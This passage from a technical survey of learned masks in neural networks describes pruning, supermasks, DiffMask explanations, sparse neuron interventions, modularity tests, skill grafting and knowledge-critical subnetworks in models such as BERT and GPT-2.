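Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Masking as an Efficient Alternative to Finetuning for Pretrained Language Models*, applied a similar method to BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT, models that learn by filling in missing words. In BERT they applied masks to 71 million of the 109 million weights. They added a randomly initialised output layer and masked it too, without training its weights.

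On eleven language tasks, from tagging parts of speech to reading comprehension, masked BERT scored within 0.7 points of fine-tuned BERT. The largest loss was with RoBERTa, which judged whether one sentence follows from another with 78.2% accuracy when fine-tuned and 69.2% when masked. That task had the fewest training examples, about 2,500. Each mask for BERT took up about 9 MB, compared with 438 MB for a fine-tuned copy.

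Results were reasonable when 3% to 10% of the weights were off at the start. With 95% off, the mask discarded most of what the model had learned. Accuracy also dropped with only 1% off, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to the mask being too hard to change. *Piggyback* did not have this problem even though its masks started with no weights off, probably because its scores all started just above the threshold.

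Several of Zhao and colleagues' findings suggest that masking is a form of training. In plots of BERT's internal vectors for film reviews, positive and negative reviews overlapped before masking and separated almost completely after it. Masks trained from different random seeds differed but performed about equally well. When the team blended the weights of a fine-tuned model and a masked one in varying proportions, accuracy stayed nearly constant throughout, so the two methods had reached the same region of good solutions.

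### Removing attention heads

In 2019 two groups masked whole attention heads to find out how many a trained model needs. That goal is closer to circuit discovery than learning a new task is.

*Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (Voita, Talbot and colleagues, 2019) studied translation models with an encoder, which reads the source sentence, and a decoder, which writes the translation. The researchers multiplied each head's output by a hard concrete gate and added the $L_0$ penalty to the translation loss. Most gates finished almost fully open or fully closed. They measured translation quality with BLEU, a score out of 100 for overlap with human reference translations.

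The encoder had 48 heads. Removing 38 of them lowered the BLEU score by 0.15 points on one standard English-to-Russian dataset, and removing 44 lowered it by 0.25 on film subtitles. With gates on all 144 heads in the model, including the decoder's, 58 heads were enough to score 29.36 on the first dataset, compared with 29.6 for the full model.

Voita and colleagues had already classified the encoder heads by what they attend to. Some heads attend to the neighbouring word, some follow a grammatical relation such as verb to subject, and one in the first layer attends to the rarest words in the sentence. A model with 17 encoder heads left still had heads of all these kinds, and the specialised heads were removed last. This suggested that learned gates could find the parts of a model that matter.

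Voita and colleagues froze only the decoder, however, and continued to train the encoder's weights along with the gates. As the number of heads fell, some heads took on new functions, and heads that had attended to neighbouring words began to track grammar too. The pruned model therefore shows that ten heads can do the encoder's work, but not that those ten did it before pruning.

Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, did no retraining. They gave each head a mask variable $\xi_h$, left it at 1, and measured how sensitive the loss was to it:

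$$I_h=\mathbb{E}_x\left|\frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial \xi_h}\right|=\mathbb{E}_x\left|\mathrm{Att}_h(x)^\top\frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial\,\mathrm{Att}_h(x)}\right| .$$

Here $\mathrm{Att}_h(x)$ is the head's output on input $x$. This head importance score is close to the later edge attribution patching score with zeros as the replacement values, but it scores whole heads instead of single edges. The absolute value is taken before averaging, so a head that helps on some inputs and hurts on others still gets a high score. Computing the score for every head takes one forward and one backward pass per example.

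Michel and colleagues then removed heads, starting with the lowest-scoring. They could take out about 20% of the heads in a large English-to-French model, and about 40% in a BERT model fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, before performance dropped noticeably. Beyond that it fell sharply. Ranking heads by the effect of removing each one alone was slower and gave worse results. This may be because removing one head at a time gives little information. Only eight of the 96 encoder heads changed the BLEU score significantly when removed alone, and four of those removals improved it.

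Most layers did nearly as well with only their single best head, but keeping only one head in the decoder's last layer of attention to the source sentence lowered the BLEU score by more than 13 points.

Voita and colleagues kept 10 of 48 encoder heads (21%) with hardly any loss. When Michel and colleagues kept 20% of the encoder's heads, BLEU fell from 36 to about 30. The comparison is loose because the two models differ in size and language, but the retraining probably explains much of the gap. Researchers still cite both papers as evidence that heads are redundant. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) does so, while noting newer work with learned gates in which a head's effect depends on context. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) offers one possible reason for the redundancy. In its simplified mathematical model of attention, heads could be pruned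 to roughly one per hidden feature in the data, however many the model started with.

### Masks on random weights

All of these masks were applied to trained networks, so their success could be due to what the networks had learned. In *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019) trained masks on untrained networks. They set the weights at random, froze them, and gave each weight a gate that was 1 with probability $\sigma(\theta)$ and 0 otherwise, training only the $\theta$'s. They called a mask that makes an untrained network do better than chance a supermask.

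They tested four small networks on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs. Each has ten classes, so chance accuracy is 10%. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

| Network and dataset | Weights | Learned mask | Learned mask, with rescaling and equal-sized weights | Trained weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 266,000 | 95.3 | 98.0 | 97.7 |
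| 2 convolutional layers, CIFAR-10 | 4.3 million | 64.4 | 66.0 | 69.2 |
| 4 convolutional layers, CIFAR-10 | 2.4 million | 65.4 | 72.5 | 75.4 |
| 6 convolutional layers, CIFAR-10 | 2.3 million | 65.3 | 76.5 | 78.3 |

For the second column of accuracies, Zhou and colleagues replaced every random weight in a layer with the same number, keeping each weight's original sign, and scaled up the weights that the mask kept to make up for the missing ones. If a mask keeps 20% of a layer, they multiply each remaining weight by five. A network whose weights within each layer differ only in sign reached 98% on MNIST, the same level as ordinary training.

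The masks kept between 11% and 93% of the weights. Training used no sparsity penalty, and the starting value of $\theta$ determined roughly how many weights remained. Each figure in the table is the best test score across these densities. This selection inflates the results slightly, but far too little to explain scores more than 50 points above chance.

Zhou and colleagues explain the effect by saying that masking is training. In earlier experiments they had pruned trained networks by setting the weights that ended up small to zero. Training had been moving many of these weights towards zero, so pruning moved them further in the same direction.

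Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, scaled this up to ImageNet. They suspected that random sampling limited the earlier method, because sampling from a large network almost never gives the same subnetwork twice. Their algorithm, edge-popup, gives every weight a score and uses the weights with the top $k$% of scores in each layer, without random sampling. The straight-through gradient updates all the scores, even for weights that are currently off, so a dropped weight can return. They also showed that when one weight replaces another leading into the same unit, the loss on that batch falls, provided the loss is smooth enough.

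Edge-popup found a subnetwork inside a randomly weighted Wide ResNet-50 that matches a trained ResNet-34 on ImageNet and has fewer weights. A Wide ResNet-50 has about 69 million weights and a ResNet-34 about 22 million, so the mask kept less than a third. No weight changed, including those in the first and last layers. *Slot Machines* (2021) replaced the on/off choice with a choice among $K$ fixed random values for each connection. On MNIST, a network with the same layer sizes as the fully connected one in the table reached 97.0% accuracy with $K = 2$ and 98.2% with $K = 8$.

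### The strong lottery ticket

The original lottery ticket hypothesis is about subnetworks that train well. Ramanujan and colleagues conjectured something stronger: a large enough network with random weights already contains a subnetwork as accurate as a trained network of the subnetwork's size. Mathematicians have since proved versions of this for finite networks of rectified units, and the result is known as the strong lottery ticket theorem. For any trained network, a large enough random network will almost certainly contain a close copy, which one can obtain just by deleting weights.

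Ramanujan and colleagues use a counting argument to suggest that a wide enough random network contains a subnetwork close to a trained one. Let $q$ be the tiny probability that a given subnetwork is close enough. If there are $S$ subnetworks, the probability that none is close enough is about $(1-q)^S$, which goes to zero as the network gets wider because $S$ grows so fast. The argument is only heuristic, since subnetworks share weights and so are not independent.

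A single connection shows why this works. Suppose 100 parallel paths lead from an input to an output, each with a random strength spread evenly between −1 and 1. The goal is to imitate a connection of strength 0.37 to within 0.05. Each path has a 5% chance of being close enough, so the chance that none of them is close enough is $0.95^{100}$, or 0.6%. The mask keeps the path closest to 0.37 and cuts the rest. Adding up several paths requires far fewer of them. Ten paths have 1,024 possible sums over a range about 5 wide, so one of the sums usually falls close to the target.

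### High accuracy without prior ability

For circuit research, the consequence is that good accuracy after masking does not show that the network could already do the task. Take a frozen network with two numbers $x$ and $y$ as input. It has two weights on each input, $+1$ and $-1$, and adds everything up:

$$s = x - x + y - y = 0 .$$

If the probability of answering "yes" is $\sigma(s)$, the network answers "yes" half the time whatever the input is. A mask trained by gradient descent on examples of the question "Is $x$ larger than $y$?" keeps the $+1$ on $x$ and the $-1$ on $y$, which gives $s=x-y$ and the right answer every time. A mask trained on the opposite question keeps the other two weights and is also always right. The original network did no better than chance on either question, so the mask stores information that came from the training examples.

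For $x=5$ and $y=2$, the masked network assigns "yes" a probability of 0.95, while the full network assigns it 0.5, a KL divergence of 0.86. This mask therefore scores well under an objective that rewards correct answers but poorly under one that rewards agreement with the full network.

Something similar happens in real networks. Mallya and colleagues also trained masks on a ResNet-50 with random weights, and it classified sketches into 250 categories with 56% accuracy, compared with 80% for the same network with ImageNet weights. Part of the random network's score comes from its trained output layer, but still only the 24-point difference is evidence about what ImageNet training had put into the weights. From 2021 on, researchers who used masks as probes also used random weights as a control.

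The size of the mask also matters, because a mask can store at most one bit per gate. The BERT masks could store up to 71 million bits and the MNIST supermask up to 266,000. Choosing 325 of the 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small takes about 2,600 bits, and a mask over 48 attention heads holds at most 48. A mask over a few dozen heads therefore has little room to build a new mechanism. Researchers began to dispute in 2024 whether a mask over thousands of edges can do so.

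## 2020 to 2022: masks on inputs and hidden states to explain a decision

A mask on a frozen network can also help explain a single prediction. The simplest method, called erasure, masks out words in the input. If a sentiment classifier still rates a review as positive when most of the words are masked, the remaining words are enough to produce that answer. An exact search for the smallest such subset is slow, because an input of 25 words has about 34 million subsets, and it is impossible on a long document. That subset may also have little to do with how the model reached its answer.

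In *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?*, De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues (2020) proposed DiffMask (short for differentiable masking) to address both problems. The method trains a small network to predict which words the model can do without.

### Predicting the mask from hidden states

A hidden state is the vector that a model computes for one token at one layer. Let $x_1,\dots,x_n$ be the input vectors and $h^{(0)},\dots,h^{(L)}$ the hidden states, with $h^{(0)}=x$. DiffMask has one small classifier for each of these $L+1$ levels. The classifier at level $k$ reads the hidden states up to $h^{(k)}$ and gives every token $i$ a vote $v_i^{(k)}$, which is 1 to keep the token and 0 to drop it. For a chosen depth $\ell$, the mask and the masked input are

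$$z_i=\prod_{k=0}^{\ell}v_i^{(k)},\qquad \hat x_i=z_i\,x_i+(1-z_i)\,b .$$

A single vote is enough to drop a token. The frozen model then runs again on the masked input $\hat x$, and training compares the new output $\hat y$ with the original output $y$.

The vector $b$ is a learned baseline. De Cao and colleagues didn't want to multiply dropped tokens by zero, because that assumes a vector of zeros carries no information. Training adjusts $b$ together with the classifiers. The same $b$ replaces every dropped token in every input, so it can't store the answer to any particular one. (Optimal ablation, from 2024, applies the same idea to circuits.)

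The objective is to keep as few tokens as possible while the output stays within a margin $m$ of the original:

$$\min_{\phi,b}\sum_x\sum_i \mathbf 1[z_i\neq 0]\quad\text{subject to}\quad D(y\,\|\,\hat y)\le m\ \text{ for every } x,$$

where $\phi$ stands for the weights of the classifiers and $D$ for a divergence such as KL. Constrained problems of this kind are hard to solve directly, so De Cao and colleagues optimise a Lagrangian, which turns the constraint into an adjustable cost:

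$$\max_{\lambda\ge0}\;\min_{\phi,b}\;\sum_x\Big(\sum_i \mathbf 1[z_i\neq 0]+\lambda\big(D(y\,\|\,\hat y)-m\big)\Big).$$

In the pruning objective of Louizos and colleagues, $\lambda$ was a fixed penalty for each open gate. Here it multiplies the divergence minus the margin, and training adjusts it. Suppose the margin is 0.5, the best four-token mask has a divergence of 0.2, and the best three-token mask has a divergence of 0.6. Their losses are $4-0.3\lambda$ and $3+0.1\lambda$. At $\lambda=1$ the three-token mask has the lower loss, but its divergence exceeds the margin, so $\lambda$ rises. Above 2.5 the four-token mask has the lower loss, and its divergence is below the margin, so $\lambda$ falls. It therefore settles around 2.5. The researcher chooses how much the output may change, and that determines the number of tokens kept.

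DiffMask uses hard concrete gates for the votes. After training, a token's score is the probability that its gate is not zero, because any non-zero value lets some information through.

A variant of the method masks hidden states instead of inputs. The classifier for layer $\ell$ reads only that layer's states and replaces some of them with a baseline specific to the layer. The model then recomputes everything above. This measures where the model stores the information it needs, whereas masking the input measures which words matter.

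### Why a shared network predicts the mask

Fitting a separate set of gates to each input would be simpler than using the classifiers, but it can lead to what De Cao and colleagues call hindsight bias. A mask fitted to one known answer can keep whatever is enough to produce that answer, even if the model relied on much more. They illustrate this with a counting task, in which the model receives a string of digits and a pair of query digits and has to determine whether the first query digit occurs more often than the second. For the string 8 8 3 1 3 9 and the query "8, 1", the answer is yes. Erasure keeps a single 8, since the model answers yes to that as well. But the model gets more than 99% of test cases right, which it could not do without counting both digits.

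A shared classifier is less able to do this, because it must work on many strings and can use only the layers up to its own. In the counting model, a feed-forward layer first combines each digit with the query, and a recurrent network (one that reads the string step by step) then counts. Before the counting starts, a classifier can detect that a digit is in the query but not which of the two digits is more common. If it always dropped the 1s, the model would give the wrong answer whenever the 1s were in the majority, so it has to keep every 8 and every 1.

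The task has a known correct explanation. De Cao and colleagues gave the feed-forward layer only two dimensions so that they could plot its states, and the states of query digits separated cleanly from the others. They concluded that this layer picks out the query digits and the recurrent network counts them, so an explanation should spread credit evenly over the query digits. They measured each method's distance from this ideal with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of KL that ranges from 0 to 0.69. DiffMask scored 0.00, while exact erasure and integrated gradients, the technique that EAP-IG later applied to edges, both scored 0.27. Two methods that inject noise into the states scored 0.18 and 0.24.

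That comparison changes several things at once. *Interpreting Graph Neural Networks for NLP With Differentiable Edge Masking* (Schlichtkrull, De Cao and Titov, 2020) isolated the effect of sharing. Its method, GraphMask, removes connections from a graph neural network, a model that passes messages along the edges of an input graph such as a parse tree. The paper again used a counting task, in which the model determines whether a graph has more edges of one colour than of another. All edges of those two colours belong in the explanation. Precision is the share of kept edges that belong there, recall is the share of edges belonging there that the method kept, and F1 combines the two.

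| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure search | 100.0 | 16.7 | 28.6 |
| GraphMask, gates fitted to each example | 96.7 | 26.2 | 41.2 |
| Integrated gradients | 88.3 | 93.5 | 90.8 |
| GraphMask, shared network | 98.8 | 100.0 | 99.4 |

The two GraphMask rows use the same kind of gate and the same objective. Gates fitted to each example separately kept almost no wrong edges but missed three quarters of the right ones. Better optimisation would not help, because erasure search solves the per-example problem directly and had even lower recall.

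Both tests are counting tasks, which suit a shared classifier because it can tell from each item alone whether the item belongs in the explanation. The protection probably also weakens with depth. Near the top of a model, the hidden states already contain most of the decision, so a classifier that reads them can select the tokens that support that decision, much as erasure would.

### Sentiment and question answering

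On real tasks nobody knows the correct explanation, so De Cao and colleagues checked the parts of the method separately. They first tested the search for gate values on a small recurrent sentiment classifier. They turned off sharing, fitted gates to each sentence of up to 25 words, and compared the results with exact erasure. Hard concrete gates found an optimal subset for 33% of sentences and usually came close, with an F1 score of 81% against the exact solution. REINFORCE found an optimal subset for 9% of sentences and had an F1 score of 74%.

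They then applied the shared version to a 12-layer BERT fine-tuned to grade film reviews from very negative to very positive. Masking 46.3% of the input tokens changed the model's F1 score from 37.9% to 38.3%, and masking 67.6% of the hidden states changed it to 38.9%. Across five random seeds, the scores of individual inputs had a standard deviation of 0.05.

The masks dropped determiners, pronouns and punctuation from the input and kept adjectives and nouns. BERT adds a marker at the start of the text and a separator at the end, and the classifier reads the marker's final hidden state. Neither token was needed as an input, but their hidden states were the most important. De Cao and colleagues suggest that the model uses the separator to collect information from the rest of the sentence.

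The question-answering experiments use a 24-layer BERT fine-tuned on SQuAD, a dataset in which each answer is a span of a given passage. One question asks where the Broncos practised for the Super Bowl. According to the passage, the Panthers used the San Jose State facility and stayed at the San Jose Marriott, while the Broncos practised at Stanford University and stayed at the Santa Clara Marriott. Erasure keeps little more than "Stanford University" and discards the question, because the model picks that span even when it sees nothing else. DiffMask keeps the words of the question, the verb "practice" in both sentences and the names of all the candidate places. It does not drop "Santa Clara Marriott" until layers 13 to 16.

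In the upper layers, DiffMask masked more than 95% of the tokens, and the model still gave its original answer over 90% of the time. When the original answer was wrong, the masks kept the tokens of the right answer about 60% of the time, which may mean that the model was still processing it as an alternative.

The model has the information to ignore a token by the layer at which DiffMask drops it, and possibly earlier, because a classifier with a single hidden layer may fail to read information that is already there. Erasure also preserves the model's answer, so an unchanged prediction doesn't show that an explanation is faithful. The case for DiffMask on real models rests mainly on the counting tests and on the limits placed on what its classifiers can read.

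### A few neurons that change the output

Masks can also locate the neurons that control an output. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) measured how individual neurons and attention heads in transformers affect gendered predictions. The effects were concentrated in a small part of the network, and some components amplified or suppressed the effects of others. Testing neurons one at a time misses such combinations, and testing every combination is impractical because there are about 120 billion ways to choose four neurons out of 1,300.

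De Cao, Schmid and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse Interventions in Language Models with Differentiable Masking*, searched for the combinations with gates. They studied a language model with two recurrent layers of 650 units each, an LSTM trained on English Wikipedia. At a chosen word $i$, they replace part of the hidden state:

$$\hat h_i=(1-m)\odot h_i+m\odot b .$$

The mask is reversed here, so a unit with $m=1$ takes the learned value in $b$ and a unit with $m=0$ keeps its own. Let $d$ be the word form that the model prefers and $t$ the alternative. Training minimises

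$$\frac{p(d\mid \hat h_i)}{p(t\mid \hat h_i)}$$

subject to a limit on the number of replaced units. A second constraint limits the expected number of gates strictly between 0 and 1, to reduce the damage from rounding after training. The last term is a KL penalty, averaged over all positions in the text, that discourages changes to other predictions. An intervention succeeds if the ratio falls below 1, which means that the model now prefers the other form.

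In the first task, the model reads a prompt like "The kid behind the tree" and predicts "avoids" or "avoid". In the second, it reads "The ranger yelled because" and predicts "he" or "she". Each direction, such as singular to plural, has its own mask and values. The researchers applied the interventions either only at the subject or at every word.

| Task | Intervention applied | Units replaced | Predictions changed | KL divergence |
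|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | At the subject | 5.7 | 91.5% | 0.035 |
| Agreement | At every word | 2.0 | 95.8% | 0.084 |
| Gender | At the subject | 5.3 | 93.9% | 0.009 |
| Gender | At every word | 3.0 | 99.9% | 0.117 |

About 0.4% of the units were therefore enough to change the verb or the pronoun in more than 90% of cases. Intervening at the subject gave similar results in five newly trained copies of the model, with an average of 4.7 units and a success rate of 88.7%.

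The units that the masks identified as handling agreement depended on where the intervention took place. With interventions at every word, the masks always selected units 79 and 776. An earlier study that ablated units one by one had identified unit 776 but missed 79. With interventions at the subject, unit 776 appeared in only a fifth of the runs, and the masks relied on units 79, 93, 498 and 630 instead. De Cao and colleagues suggest that these units write the subject's number into a memory that other units then hold.

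Their method also compared well with alternatives on agreement. REINFORCE needed 3.6 hours to reach 87.6% with 6 units, while the hard concrete gates took half an hour. Zeroing the 26 units that integrated gradients ranked highest changed only 31.5% of predictions, but this comparison is uneven because the hard concrete method learned its replacement values instead of using zeros.

De Cao and colleagues argue that the units they found play no other discernible role, because removing the KL penalty made little difference. This is true of interventions at the subject, where the divergence was 0.034 without the penalty and 0.035 with it. But for interventions at every word, the penalty reduced the divergence from 0.131 to 0.084 for agreement and from 0.176 to 0.117 for gender, so in that case the units also affect other predictions.

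The learned values for unit 79 were −0.96 to force a singular verb and 0.99 to force a plural one, close to the ends of an LSTM unit's output range. Setting the unit to such extreme values shows that it can control whether the verb is singular or plural, but is weaker evidence that the model normally uses it for this. The best support for normal use is the independent discovery of unit 776.

### One input or a whole task

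DiffMask gives each input its own mask, while the sparse interventions use one mask for a whole task, as circuit discovery does. Suppose a model solves a task with head A on half the inputs and head B on the other half. A mask for one input should contain a single head and can show which one the model used. A task-wide mask must contain both, and it can't show that the model needs only one of them at a time. Explaining why a model misread a particular sentence therefore requires a mask for that input, while finding which parts of the model handle agreement requires a task-wide mask.

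A task-wide mask is partly protected against hindsight bias because it must work on every input, but it can still exploit regularities in the dataset. If every string in the counting task had more 8s than 1s, a mask could discard the whole counting mechanism and keep only what makes the model answer yes.

DiffMask looks for a few parts to keep while replacing the rest, whereas the sparse interventions look for a few parts to replace. For an OR gate with both inputs on, the smallest circuit contains one input, but the smallest effective intervention replaces both. A search for the smallest sufficient set can therefore miss a backup route that a search for the smallest effective intervention would find. For an AND gate with both inputs on, the smallest circuit contains both inputs, but replacing one is enough to change the output. *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild* (Yu, Niu and colleagues,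 2024) cites the 2022 work as a precedent for testing completeness by removing a circuit and measuring what the model can still do.

Chintam, Beloch and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying and Adapting Transformer-Components Responsible for Gender Bias*, turned DiffMask into a task-wide method for GPT-2 small. They wanted one set of attention heads to fine-tune against gender bias, so they replaced DiffMask's classifiers with a single trainable gate per head. They also replaced the learned baseline with interchange ablation, so on "The nurse said that", a masked head's output is swapped for its output on "The man said that". Training maximizes the change in the predicted pronoun while keeping few gates open and changing the rest of the output little.

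Chintam and colleagues compared the mask's ten highest-scoring heads with the top ten from causal mediation analysis, which ranks heads by their individual effects, and from ACDC. All three methods shared five heads, while three random sets of ten from the 144 heads would share 0.05 on average. Four of the mask's heads appeared in neither of the other sets. Chintam and colleagues think this may be because only the mask's objective required leaving the rest of the output distribution unchanged.

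## 2020 to 2026: masks on weights to locate functions, knowledge and skills

A network that performs several functions may use separate weights for each or the same weights for all of them. To find out which, *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2020) trains a network on a whole task, freezes its weights, and then trains a separate mask over them for each subtask. The weights a mask keeps are the module for that subtask.

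They mask weights because a neuron can act as a mere wire. Two functions may pass their results through the same neuron and still use different weights to compute them. The gates use the straight-through Gumbel estimator, because a soft mask could rescale the weights and thereby change the function that the network performs. The penalty is

$$\alpha\sum_i l_i ,$$

where $l_i$ is the trainable number that sets gate $i$'s probability of being open, $\sigma(l_i)$. Its slope is $\alpha$ wherever the gate stands, whereas the $L_0$ penalty has almost no slope for gates that are nearly always open. Csordás and colleagues choose $\alpha$ by training a mask on the full task and raising $\alpha$ until accuracy begins to suffer, then reducing it slightly.

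### Separate functions and repeated functions

A modular network should use different weights for different functions and reuse weights when it needs the same function again.

To test for the first property, Csordás and colleagues trained networks to add or multiply two two-digit numbers, modulo 100, with an extra input specifying the operation. With only its addition weights left, a feedforward network got every addition right and every multiplication wrong, usually adding the numbers instead of multiplying them. A recurrent network with only its addition weights left got 3% of multiplications right, and most of its answers were neither the sum nor the product.

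The separation was only partial. The multiplication mask kept 3.8 times as many weights as the addition mask, and the two masks shared many weights in the first and last layers. When Csordás and colleagues removed the weights that the multiplication mask had kept, the feedforward network's accuracy on addition fell to 20%, so addition depended on weights that multiplication also used.

In the test for reuse, the network received four numbers and had to output $a+b$ and $c+d$, each with its own input and output units. The operation is identical, so one adder would be enough. These are the accuracies in per cent, where chance is 1%:

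| Weights left in the network | Feedforward, $a+b$ | Feedforward, $c+d$ | Recurrent, $a+b$ | Recurrent, $c+d$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask for $a+b$ | 100 | 1 | 100 | 1 |
| All except the mask for $a+b$ | 20 | 94 | 2 | 100 |
| Mask for $c+d$ | 1 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| All except the mask for $c+d$ | 92 | 21 | 99 | 2 |

Removing the weights for one sum hardly affected the other, so the networks had learned addition twice. The masks can detect sharing. Csordás and colleagues copied one pair's input and output weights over the other's, which made the two sums indistinguishable to the hidden layers. The two masks then kept almost the same hidden weights.

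In another check, they left the input and output layers whole and inverted the mask only in the hidden layers. The network still got about 90% of answers right on both sums, including the one whose hidden weights they had removed. It apparently had several ways to compute the same answer, and the mask had isolated one of them.

Csordás and colleagues conclude that whether tasks share weights depends more on where their inputs and outputs are in the network than on whether their computations are alike. They suspect that networks have difficulty routing data to a common module without also transforming it. There was also little pressure on the networks to reuse weights. The addition and multiplication network had five layers of 2,000 units, although three layers of 400, 400 and 200 units could do the task. The amount of sharing changed with network size.

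### Weights that only some examples need

The same method can show whether a network follows a general rule. SCAN is a dataset of commands such as "jump twice", which a model must translate into "JUMP JUMP". Csordás and colleagues trained networks on a random sample of all commands, so the networks could handle every kind of command. The researchers then trained a mask on a subset in which "jump" appears only on its own, while other verbs appear in combinations like "walk twice".

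Accuracy on combinations with "jump" dropped sharply under the mask. If the network had used one rule for "twice", the mask would have had to keep it for "walk twice", and "jump twice" should still have worked. In the last layer of the recurrent network, the mask had removed almost half the weights leading to the output "JUMP". Csordás and colleagues take this as evidence that the network had learned separate patterns for particular combinations.

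The conclusion is stronger than the evidence, because a mask trained on a narrow dataset can rely on regularities specific to that dataset. This mask may have kept a shortcut for "jump" on its own and discarded part of a general rule that the full network still uses.

Csordás and colleagues found a similar result in image classifiers. They trained a mask on nine of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and tested it on the tenth, keeping the output layer's connections for all ten. Accuracy on the missing class fell by 40% to 60% in a small network and by almost 100% in a ResNet-110. Here too the mask may do more than drop unused weights. If cats are the missing class, a network that can't recognise them mislabels fewer dogs as cats, so training on the other nine classes rewards the removal of cat detectors.

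Because masks can create new abilities in random networks, Csordás and colleagues tested whether theirs had done so by masking only the early or only the late layers. If a mask had changed the computation, the masked half would no longer fit the other half, and accuracy would fall. Accuracy dropped little in almost every case, and the main exception was a very large network on the double-addition task. Two masks trained separately for the same pair of CIFAR-10 classes also agreed closely. Their intersection over union, the number of weights that both keep divided by the number that at least one keeps, averaged 93%.

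*Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks* (2026) extracts subnetworks without training masks, by measuring how the output changes when a weight is removed. It reports that these subnetworks do best on their own rules but keep some accuracy on others, depending on the task. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) suggest that weights may be the wrong place to look for modules. They find that networks without specialised neurons often separate their functions along other directions in activation space, which a rotation or another linear map can reveal.

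### Grafting a skill

Fine-tuning changes millions of weights, most of them slightly. Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, looked for the few changes that give the model its new skill. They take the pretrained weights $\theta_{\text{pre}}$, the fine-tuned weights $\theta_{\text{ft}}$ and a mask $\gamma$, and build a grafted model:

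$$\bar\theta(\gamma)=\theta_{\text{pre}}+\gamma\odot(\theta_{\text{ft}}-\theta_{\text{pre}}).$$

A weight with a gate of 1 takes its fine-tuned value, and a weight with a gate of 0 goes back to its pretrained value instead of to zero. Setting every gate to 0 gives the pretrained language model, which still works, so the mask covers only the changes made by fine-tuning.

The search starts from a set $\gamma_{\text{base}}$ of the weights that moved most during fine-tuning, and a trainable number $S$ for each weight determines whether to change its membership:

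$$\gamma=\gamma_{\text{base}}\odot(1-\sigma(S))+(1-\gamma_{\text{base}})\odot\sigma(S).$$

All values of $\sigma(S)$ start near 0, so $\gamma$ starts near $\gamma_{\text{base}}$. Training minimises the task loss for only 100 steps. It has no sparsity penalty because stopping early keeps the region small. The learning rate is $10^7$, presumably because the sigmoid is almost flat where $S$ starts.

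For RoBERTa-base, the grafted regions held at most 0.01% of the weights, fewer than 8,500, and recovered more than 95% of the fine-tuned accuracy. With the larger training sets, grafting lowered average accuracy from 92.0% to 91.3% on tasks with one input sentence and from 84.3% to 80.9% on tasks with two. For GPT-2, the regions held 0.05% of the weights. Choosing the weights that had changed most during fine-tuning worked much worse at this size.

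The grafted models' calibration error, the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, was 2.5 points on the single-sentence tasks, compared with 7.5 after ordinary fine-tuning. Some grafted models also transferred better to unfamiliar data. Panigrahi and colleagues interpret these results as a sign of a purer form of the skill, but they also mean the grafted model behaves differently from the model it is supposed to explain.

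The choice of weights could itself carry information about the task, since specifying which 8,500 of 85 million weights to use takes about 125,000 bits. When Panigrahi and colleagues retrained only the chosen weights from their pretrained values, accuracy was similar to or slightly higher than with grafting. On a question-answering task called QNLI, the retrained model scored 87.4% and the graft 84.7%. But the retrained model transferred less well to SNLI, a different dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, where it scored 66.4% and the graft 80.1%. The values from ordinary fine-tuning therefore matter as well as the positions.

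Whether a skill is concentrated in a few weights also depends on how the model was trained. These results used stochastic gradient descent. Models fine-tuned on one task with AdamW, a widely used optimiser, had no small region that worked unless the researchers added an $L_1$ penalty on how far the weights moved. When they fine-tuned one model on eight datasets at once, the regions for different tasks hardly overlapped, even with AdamW. Each region helped mainly with its own task and similar ones, and the union of several regions kept about 70% of the accuracy gains on their tasks.

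*Localize-and-Stitch* (2024) controls the size of the region with an $L_1$ constraint instead of early stopping. When merging several fine-tuned models into one, its results were similar on language tasks and better on image tasks. *Crafting Reversible SFT Behaviors in Large Language Models* (2026) also masks the changes that fine-tuning made, but each gate covers a whole row or column of a weight matrix, so it needs far fewer gates.

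### Masks trained for removal

A mask can also locate weights by what the model loses without them. In *Discovering Knowledge-Critical Subnetworks in Pretrained Language Models*, Bayazit, Foroutan and colleagues (2023) use masks this way to look for the weights behind particular facts in GPT-2. Each fact is a triplet such as (house, IsA, building), which becomes the prompt "A house is a" with "building" as the right answer. They want a small set of weights whose removal makes the model fail on a chosen group of facts and leaves everything else intact.

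If $m$ is 1 for the weights in this set, the remaining model has the weights $(1-m)\odot\theta$. Let $p$ be the output distribution of the original model, $p_{1-m}$ that of the remaining model, and $U$ a uniform distribution over the vocabulary. The loss has four parts:

$$\begin{aligned}\mathcal L={}&\lambda_1\,\mathbb E_{x\in K_T}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(U\,\|\,p_{1-m})+\lambda_2\,\mathbb E_{x\in K_C}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,p_{1-m})\\&+\lambda_3\,\mathbb E_{x\in D_{LM}}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,p_{1-m})+\frac{\lambda_4}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sigma(l_i).\end{aligned}$$

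The first term makes the remaining model's predictions on the target facts $K_T$ as uncertain as possible. The next two keep its predictions close to the original model's on other facts, $K_C$, and on ordinary text from Wikipedia, $D_{LM}$. The last term limits the share of the $N$ masked weights that the set contains. The gates are the same kind Csordás and colleagues used. Bayazit and colleagues mask only the upper half of the layers.

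They measure the effect with perplexity, roughly one divided by the probability the model gives the right word. The table shows how much perplexity rose in GPT-2 small, averaged over seven groups of 11 to 19 facts from WordNet, a database of word meanings. The original perplexities were 162.4 on the target facts, 73.2 on other facts and 37.7 on text.

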